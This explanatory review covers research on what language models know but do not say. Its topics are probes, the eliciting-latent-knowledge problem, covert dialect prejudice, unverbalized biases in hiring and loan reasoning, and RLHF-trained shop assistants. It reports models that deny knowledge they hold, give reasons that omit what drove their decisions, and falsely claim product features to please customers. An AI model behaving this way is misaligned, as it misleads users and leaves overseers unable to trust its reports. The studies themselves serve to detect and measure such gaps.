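# What language models know but do not say: cases, causes and ways to detect the gap

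## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A large language model can carry information in its internal state that its answer leaves out or contradicts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic problems, half with valid conclusions and half with invalid ones, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered YES every time, but a simple classifier that read the numbers inside the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

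Latent knowledge is information that someone can recover from a model's internal state or indirect behaviour, but that the model's stated answer omits or contradicts. The gap is the measured difference between what is recovered and what the model says. *Structured but Silent* (2026) traces reports of such gaps to 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell, who found that internal states tracked whether a statement was true even when the model's output was overconfident in a falsehood.

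### From text to activations to an answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, an MLP (a small neural network) transforms each token's list, and both add their results to the list they received. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *Undercurrent* (2026) describes it as the standard place to look inside a model. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them per token at every layer, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

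After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again to produce the next token.

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on the logit margin, which is the score for YES minus the score for NO. With scores of 7.2 and 5.1, the margin is 2.1, and YES is about 89% likely if those are the only two options. A program that always picks the higher score outputs YES whether the margin is 0.1 or 9, so most of the information in the margin is lost. Most of the information in the 4,096 final activations has already been lost by reducing them to a single margin. Villuri and colleagues point out that later steps cannot restore this information, so the best possible prediction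 from the final activations is at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the word. Some gap between what a model knows and what it says should therefore be expected in any model, even one that conceals nothing.

We can look for what a model knows in its text, its answer scores and its activations. Ordinary users get only the text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) mainly criticizes this limit, because a supervisor has to guess from the finished text what the computation already contained.

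Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property. They run the model on labeled examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Then they test the probe on examples it has not seen. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in image recognition, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how developers have since turned it into a safety monitor that takes little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early "truth" probes failed on negated sentences, which suggests they had learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in their training data. Careful studies now include controls for this.

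The 0.96 above is an AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. It measures ranking and does not depend on the cut-off for a YES, so the margin in the logic test could reach an AUC of 0.89 even though every answer was YES.

Newer alternatives to probes give their results in sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes LatentQA, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) broadens this training so that such a model can answer questions unlike those it was trained on.

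### What training rewards

A base model comes from the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues documents and has no particular disposition to help anyone. Post-training is all the training after that stage. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply preference training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a model of their ratings scores highly. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

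The reward in this last stage depends only on the prompt and the text of the answer, so two models that gave identical answers for different internal reasons would earn identical rewards. Training changes the activations by changing the weights that compute them, but it favours those changes only for their effect on the text. Villuri and colleagues infer that a model could learn to sound sure of an answer even when its internal evidence is against it. Whether preference training does this in practice is an empirical question. It cannot be the only source of gaps, because base models have them too. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the judgements implicit in a model's probabilities with those it gave when prompted for them. Among the base versions of Google's Gemma 3, in the languages with the most data, the difference was 0.473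 for the smallest model and 0.070 for the largest.

### "Knows" relative to a test

Researchers have no agreed definition of knowledge for language models, so they define it by a procedure. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact using a method that scores candidate answers. Each correct answer is paired with each plausible wrong one, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For the capital of France, the correct answers might be "Paris" and "the city of Paris" and the wrong ones "London", "Lyon" and "New York", which makes six pairs. If the method scores "Lyon" above "the city of Paris" but gets the other five pairs right, the model's knowledge of the fact is 5/6, or about 0.83, relative to that method.

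A method for measuring what a model knows can be external, using only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, or internal, using its activations as well. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method beats every external one by a clear margin. Nobody can try every external method, so in practice the finding shows only that the internal method beats the external ones the researchers tried.

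Villuri and colleagues define the gap differently. For them, a model knows a verdict to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the activations, and expresses it to the degree that someone could predict it from the answer. The size of the gap depends on what counts as internal and what counts as expressed. In their logic test, the gap is large when measured against the answers (0.96 against 0.50), but less than 0.08 when measured against the margin, which Gekhman and colleagues would count as external.

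Defining knowledge by recovery can credit the model with knowledge that belongs to the decoder. The activations derive from the prompt, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the verdict from the prompt by itself. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum partly addresses this, since a weighted sum can do little reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) offers no formal definition of knowledge, but its informal criteria go beyond recovery. They include that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and that the model performs better because it does. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by adding a direction to the activations (steering) or removing one (ablation) and checking whether the output changes.

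Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models lack even implicit beliefs about what their expressions mean. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found it useful to describe highly capable models this way. Defining knowledge as what can be recovered from a model works whichever side is right, but it supports claims only about information, not about conviction or intent.

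### Ignorance, silence and falsehood

A wrong or unhelpful answer is weak evidence of a gap, because the model may not know the answer. In another test, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves across a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. On long paths the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, hardly better than guessing, so there was almost no knowledge to recover. A false answer in such a case is an honest mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as honest if it gives the value that the speaker considers most probable. Its example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with a 99% record and is still honest when repeating one of their rare errors.

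The logic test is different because the model had the verdict and attempted the question but failed to express the verdict. In an omission, every sentence of the model's reply may be true, but the reply leaves out what mattered. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a medical example of omission, in which a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98 while the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards.

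Evasion occurs in response to a direct question. The model declines, changes the subject or answers in generalities, as it might when someone asks about a politically censored event. A refusal looks the same whether or not the model has the facts, so evasion counts as a gap only when a separate test recovers them.

A model can also state a falsehood outright. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that fit a female user and to deny, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. The contradiction can be found without examining the model's internals, because its replies in one conversation reveal what it denies knowing in another. Such replies are the "indirect behaviour" in the definition of latent knowledge.

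### Two reporters with the same reward

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of training a model to report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a vault with a diamond in it. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions, and it carries out whichever series leads to a video that people like. Some series let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow have represented the tampering, even though the people watching don't know about it.

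The natural remedy is to attach a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. But two very different reporters pass this training. The direct translator puts what the model has worked out into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

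Friedl and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a human engineer teaches an AI to judge whether computer code is correct. Three programs are enough to show the problem.

| Program | Is it correct? | Engineer's belief | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | No | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
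| Bug too subtle for the engineer | No | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If the training set contains only programs like the first two, both reporters have every answer marked correct, so the reward doesn't favour either. Adding the third would penalise the honest reporter, because the engineer would mark its answer wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same ambiguity in chatbots, where a model that people reward for true answers may learn either to tell the truth or to say what people believe is true.

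The Center's researchers proposed training methods meant to favour the translator over the human simulator, then looked for a case that would defeat each one. One method was to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may have to grow as the AI's picture of the world becomes more detailed, while the model of the human stays the same size, so for a large enough AI the simulator could be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A simulator can also earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a human would find plausible.

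Friedl and colleagues have since proved two theorems about this difficulty. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable AI ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges AIs only by their behaviour, and has no preference among equally capable ones, may still produce the simulator. The second result means that such a method cannot guarantee honesty, but it gives no estimate of how often dishonesty would result, and a real training process might happen to favour the translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to make honesty more likely by training a model under several explicit standards of oversight, from poor to good, in the hope that in use it will answer as if to an ideal evaluator.

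The other approach is to read the model's activations instead of relying on its behaviour alone. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarises an early test by Mallen and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers often recovered the right answer regardless of the model's output. But a probe also learns from human labels, and Christiano and colleagues had already warned that someone looking inside the vault's AI for "there is a diamond" might instead find "a human thinks there is a diamond". An experimenter can distinguish the two only in cases where what a human would think differs from the truth, and where the experimenter knows the truth.

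## Dialect and names: judgements of people that the model does not state

A judgement about a stranger's character usually has no correct answer, so researchers can test a model by giving it the same content twice, changing only a cue to the person's race, and seeing whether the judgement changes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this with African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and Standardized American English. Recent models described Black people in flattering terms when a prompt mentioned race, but associated the speaker with traits such as laziness and aggression when the prompt contained only the dialect.

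### Matched guise probing

Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. In place of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The translation replaces "I be" with "I am" and "cus they be feelin" with "because they feel", and neither version mentions race.

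The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to a particular adjective as the next word. They then compared the two probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after the dialect tweet and 0.3% after its translation. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. If a second pair of tweets gives 0.3% both times, its logarithm is 0, and the average over the two pairs is about 0.35. For n pairs, the preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), writes the score of an adjective x as

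q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x after dialect text i) / p(x after standard text i) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with the dialect. A common word gains no advantage, because its frequency raises both probabilities alike. Small differences in a prompt can change these probabilities, so the researchers averaged over several wordings. They also repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since speakers of different dialects often talk about different things, and the results were broadly the same.

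The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans chose from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Another study repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that the adjectives they associated with the dialect best matched the stereotypes from 1933. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives 0.162, GPT-3.5 scored 0.466 against the 1933 answers and 0.230 against those from 2012.

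The same procedure works for jobs. Across 84 occupations, the models were on average slightly less likely to associate a dialect speaker with a job (mean score −0.046). The jobs they associated least with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, and those they associated most included cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although for GPT-3.5 alone this relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

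The researchers described a trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, and used the tweets as the statements. They counted the outcome that the model rated more probable, after correcting for its general bias towards one word or the other. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases with the dialect and 62.1% without it. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% without it. Tweets about bad dreams have no bearing on guilt, so these figures show the direction in which dialect shifts a model's decisions when it has no relevant evidence. They don't predict how often dialect would change the outcome of a case with real evidence.

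Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "ain't" or the habitual "be", were enough to produce the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

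### Overt and covert stereotypes

Hofmann and colleagues call a stereotype overt if it appears when the prompt names a race, and covert if it appears when the prompt uses the dialect without naming a race. GPT-4's five strongest overt associations with Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Its five strongest covert associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

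Both lists come from the model's output probabilities, not its activations. The "said" side is therefore what the model would tend to say about a named race, and the "inside" side is its indirect behaviour. This is good evidence that dialect changes the model's judgement of a speaker. It doesn't show that the model has identified the speaker as Black, or that it has a single opinion of Black people that it reveals in one setting and withholds in the other.

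The researchers tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the two kinds of stereotype by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without RLHF, with GPT-3.5, which had it. They scored the top five adjectives for favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives, race named | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
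| Favourability, race named | −0.221 | 1.047 |
| Top adjectives, dialect only | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

(The journal version prints the first favourability score without its minus sign, but its own test statistic fits only the negative value in the preprint.)

The overt view changed from mildly negative to clearly positive, while the covert view stayed very negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides racism without removing it. They suggest this happens because developers know about overt racism and train against it, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

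Each average comes from only nine prompts, so the comparison could have missed a modest change in the covert view. Human feedback was also not the only difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example answers and made other changes. The result fits the idea that training changed the model's stated views without changing its covert ones, but it cannot show that human feedback was the cause.

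### The same model before and after post-training

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Aligned but Blind* by testing Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, using word associations instead of dialect. In the explicit version, the model rated how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit version, it matched the words itself. Post-training cut biased answers in the explicit version from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the implicit version, the share of answers that matched "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random matching would give 50%.

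The researchers then examined how the smaller Llama 3 8B internally interpreted "black" and "white". They copied the activations for these words from the association test into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. Activations from the base model favoured neither answer by much. Those from the post-trained model raised the probability of "color" by 0.188 more than that of "race", almost exactly as much as when the original prompt made clear that the words were colours. Activations for names such as DeShawn and Jake favoured "race" instead.

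Sun and colleagues infer that the post-trained model often fails to represent race when the wording is ambiguous, so whatever it has learned about avoiding racial bias is not triggered. They tested this by replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a phrase that was plainly about race, and biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. If they are right, post-training made the model less likely to represent race, rather than leaving it with a racial judgement that it does not state.

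Their finding also casts doubt on what the implicit test measures. A model that reads "black" as a colour may match it with guilt or weapons because English speakers associate those things with darkness, not because of any view about people. When names replaced the two words, the post-trained 70B model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. The rise to 91.4% is therefore weak evidence that post-training made the model more prejudiced against Black people. This doubt does not apply to matched guise probing, because dialect has no such double meaning.

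### Dialect in newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to three newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked each to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models still rated the dialect versions worse, and the difference grew when they were given both versions side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants. These ratings are part of the model's answer, so the prejudice is hidden only in that nobody has mentioned race. A user who sees a single rating cannot notice the prejudice.

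The difference grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which naming race made the models more positive, but the two tests named different things. A label such as "AAVE" (African American Vernacular English) identifies how a tweet is written, and the model was rating the tweet's content. Hofmann and colleagues named Black people and gave no text to rate. A model could have learned to describe Black people favorably without learning to rate writing in their dialect favorably.

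The effect extends to models that label text for researchers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of texts with identical content in the two dialects and concluded that the models' labels reproduce racial stereotypes.

Dialect matters for users as well as for the people a model describes. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. Some requests began by stating the user's profile, such as a Black male sales executive, while others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American English. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, a Black profile raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with a White one, while an instruction in dialect raised it by only 0.6 points compared with standard English. The other model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never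 refused.

Only about 2% of the refusals were outright. In the rest, the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, so much of the 7.5 points may reflect confusion more than caution. Haq and Saldías also measured how negative the answers were compared with the Wikipedia text that the sentences came from. Answers to users who said they were Black were less negative than answers to White users (−0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1), while answers to users who wrote in dialect were more negative (+0.006). These differences are tiny, and the dialect condition relied on a single, rather stylised instruction that the researchers wrote with a language model's help. Still, like the GPT-4 word lists, they suggest more careful treatment when the user names a race than when the user's language implies it.

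### Reward models and dialect

Any bias in a reward model, which predicts people's choices in RLHF, can pass into the model it helps to train. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then used a set of translation rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English and tested the models again. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in standard English, but scored the answer that gave out the PIN higher when the exchange was in dialect.

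All 17 models also gave lower scores to the converted answers than to the originals, and they preferred a standard English reply even when the user had written in dialect. The conversion may partly explain this, because speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar machine conversions at only 3 out of 5, and a reward model might give any awkward text a lower score. On pairs written by people, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no clear preference.

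Preference training probably discourages a model from writing in African American English, but the evidence that reward models penalize the dialect itself is weaker. Neither result explains where the covert stereotypes come from. A reward model scores the assistant's own answers, and an assistant can learn to write standard English without learning to judge people who don't more harshly. GPT-3 had the stereotypes without any training on human feedback, which suggests that they come from the text it learned to predict.

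### Hiring decisions and the reasons given for them

Names are another cue to race, and hiring is another place to look for the gap because a model can be asked to explain its decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changed only the candidate's name and pronouns, and included an instruction not to discriminate in every prompt. With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompt added details of a real employer, such as the description of company culture on Meta's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

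This is the opposite direction from the dialect results. A name may prompt a learned correction that a dialect does not, because a name is an easily recognised sign of race. Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect, so their experiment can't confirm this. To check whether the culture page's language about diversity was responsible for the gaps, they removed that language, and the gaps remained.

Some models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. In the conditions with a significant gap, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in that reasoning. The researchers looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They found 63 résumés for which its decision changed when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

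In one of these cases, the résumé described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the candidate was named "Tamika Williams", the model granted an interview on the grounds that the skills were transferable to a technology company. When the name was "Todd Baker", it rejected the same candidate for lacking experience at modern technology companies. Either argument would look reasonable on its own. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a single reversal could be chance. The evidence that names mattered is therefore the overall gap, not any one pair.

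Karvonen and Marks also tested whether information about race and gender inside the model was causing the gap. They averaged a model's activations separately over texts about Black people and texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the groups averaged 2 and 6, for example, activations at 2.3 and 5.5 would both move to 4. They did the same for gender, at every token and every layer.

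This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is strong evidence that the models inferred race from the résumé and that the inference affected their decisions. Matched guise probing cannot show this.

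The edit was not perfectly precise, though. It raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Treating everyone like the favoured group would close the 12-point gap but raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit must have changed something else. Karvonen and Marks also could edit the activations only of open models, so this evidence does not come from the commercial models, such as Claude and GPT-4o, whose written reasoning they examined.

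### Searching for factors the reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which biases to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. A language model reads some applications and suggests features that might affect a decision, then writes versions of each application with and without each feature. Suppose that, of 1,000 résumés, a model accepts 70 only with a woman's name and 30 only with a man's. The effect is 4 percentage points in favour of women. The method then checks the reasoning for the 100 résumés where the decision changed, and reports an unverbalized bias if gender appears as a reason in no more than 30% of them.

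Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven had an unverbalized bias towards women, and five had one towards candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of these biases were 3 to 5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one such case, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version of the application, but said in the other that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Some of the biases concerned language, as in the dialect studies. Two Gemma 3 models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application had a more formal tone, without giving tone as a reason.

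The method found 85% of the biases that the researchers had planted and told a model to keep out of its reasoning. It is less able to rule out side effects of the rewriting, because changing a name or sentence can alter more than the intended feature. Because the method doesn't look at activations, it can show that a feature influenced the decision and that the reasoning left it out, but not that the model represented this influence. A model might use race without having access to the fact that it does, and then asking it for its real reasons would not help.

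Training a model to reason at length did not reduce its unverbalized biases on loans, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as a related model without that training. Among the seven models, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The method still counts this as a mention, so a model can pass the test by denying that race matters, even if the denial is false.

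## Product advice before and after RLHF

Product advice is easier to check than loan decisions, which have no single correct answer and so leave studies of hidden bias to infer what influenced the model. With product advice, researchers can write the facts into the model's prompt and compare them with what it tells the customer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models from Meta this way, before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying customers. When the prompt said that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before the training and 68% of the time after.

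### The shopping scenarios

The model plays an online shop's assistant, and a customer has to choose among three versions of a product, such as a television. The customer can see the prices but not the features, so they must ask about the one that matters, such as 8K resolution. The assistant has a list of eight features for each version.

Liang and colleagues made three variants of 1,200 of these scenarios, 3,600 in all, in which the wanted feature was listed as present, absent or not specified in the cheapest product. The researchers chose the cheapest product because customers would most like to find the feature at the lowest price, so an honest "no" or "I don't know" is especially disappointing.

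The trained models came from the same group's earlier work, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). For the shopping task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, each between conversations with two different shops' assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the more satisfactory service before finding out whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The "human feedback" in this RLHF was therefore simulated, but in all ten scenarios the researchers checked, the model's preference matched that of a majority of 30 people.

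Liang and colleagues call their starting models base models, but the replies they quote read like a chat assistant's, so these models had probably already had some post-training. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra training for customer satisfaction, not the effect of RLHF as a whole.

In one example, the customer wants a microwave with a quick-start button. The product list includes this feature for ovens A ($471) and C ($566) but doesn't specify it for oven B ($377). Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b's output named A and C and described the list as unclear about B. (It then recommended C as the most affordable, an ordinary mistake.) After RLHF, its output listed all three as having the button and recommended B.

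### Belief, claim and the Bullshit Index

The researchers estimated the model's belief, p, by asking it whether the product had the feature, with yes and no as numbered answers, and taking the probability it gave to "yes". This "inside" measure does not use the model's activations. For the "said" measure, they used another language model to classify the assistant's reply as claiming that the product had the feature, claiming that it did not, or expressing uncertainty.

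The Bullshit Index (BI) measures how far the claims are from following the beliefs:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief when the assistant claimed the feature, μ₀ is the average when it denied the feature, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of cases where it claimed the feature. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, written for the case where one of the two variables can only be 0 or 1.

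Suppose that a model has these beliefs about whether five televisions can play 3D films, and that two assistants make different claims from them:

| Television | Belief | Claims of assistant A | Claims of assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.1 | No | Yes |

The beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.316. For assistant A, the average belief is 0.85 where it says yes and 0.267 where it says no, and q is 0.4. This gives r = (0.583 / 0.316) × 0.490 = 0.90 and an index of 0.10. For assistant B, both averages are 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1. An assistant that reversed all of A's claims would have an r of −0.90 but the same index of 0.10, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of r to distinguish lying from sincerity.

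The index is undefined for an assistant that says yes to all five, because μ₀ then doesn't exist. It also allows only two kinds of claim, so a reply of "not specified" must either count as a denial or be excluded.

### What the training changed

The table gives the share of replies in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the wanted feature.

| Feature in the product list | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
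|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Only the claims in the first row agreed with the list. When the list did not specify the feature, Llama-3-8b expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of its replies before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. With all three conditions weighted equally, the share of its replies that agreed with the list fell from about 71% to 44%.

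The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, so the correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. Liang and colleagues report these values for the original scenarios as a whole and give no separate index for each condition.

Satisfaction rose by 48% after the training, according to *RLHS*, and more than 80% of replies received the top rating of 5. Liang and colleagues measured how useful the advice was by scoring what the customer bought. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

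As training went on, the ratings rose but usefulness fell. Llama-2-7b ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average usefulness of −0.71, which means its customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. Training with a different method, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, produced an average rating of 0.95 and an average usefulness of −0.51.

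Some of the misleading replies contained no false statement. When a customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, Llama-3-8b after RLHF replied that option B was the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". The list did not specify B's filter, and the reply did not mention that two other vacuums definitely had the right one. Liang and colleagues call this kind of omission paltering. After RLHF, paltering in the shopping scenarios rose by 57.8% and confident claims without evidence by 55.6%. Paltering also became more closely linked to bad purchases. Other things being equal, it was associated with a usefulness score 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower after.

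These labels are less reliable than the claim rates. A language model assigned them, and although it agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, the raters hardly agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The effects were much smaller in 2,400 scenarios where assistants gave other kinds of advice. There, the four forms of misleading language that the researchers counted rose by 8% to 10%.

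### Confused or indifferent?

If RLHF had confused the model about the products, the model would also have answered the belief question wrongly. Its claims would still have matched its beliefs, and the index would have stayed low. Because the index rose, Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

The index could also have risen because the training made the model worse at answering the belief question. Its answers would then have become noisier, and their correlation with anything else would have fallen. Comparing the belief answers with the product list before and after training could rule this out, but Liang and colleagues do not report that comparison. *RLHS* gives some grounds for this concern. On a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains made-up information, the same kind of training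 lowered Llama-3-8b's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Those questions had nothing to do with selling, so the training seems to have affected forced-choice answers as well as sales talk.

The index also rises when a model answers yes more readily, even if its answers still follow its beliefs. In the television example, an assistant that denied the feature only for the fifth set, the one least likely to have it, would score 0.37 instead of A's 0.10. In the logic test, the model that answered YES to every problem had a similar bias, but its logit margin still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones.

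The difference in format matters most when the list does not specify the feature. The belief question offers only yes and no, so the model has to guess. An honest assistant would tell the customer that the feature was not specified whether it put the probability at 0.3 or 0.8, and this would weaken the correlation even though the assistant was not indifferent to truth. Answer probabilities also depend on how a question is phrased, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The researchers used the same format before and after training, so the mismatch alone cannot explain the rise, but it makes the size of the rise hard to interpret.

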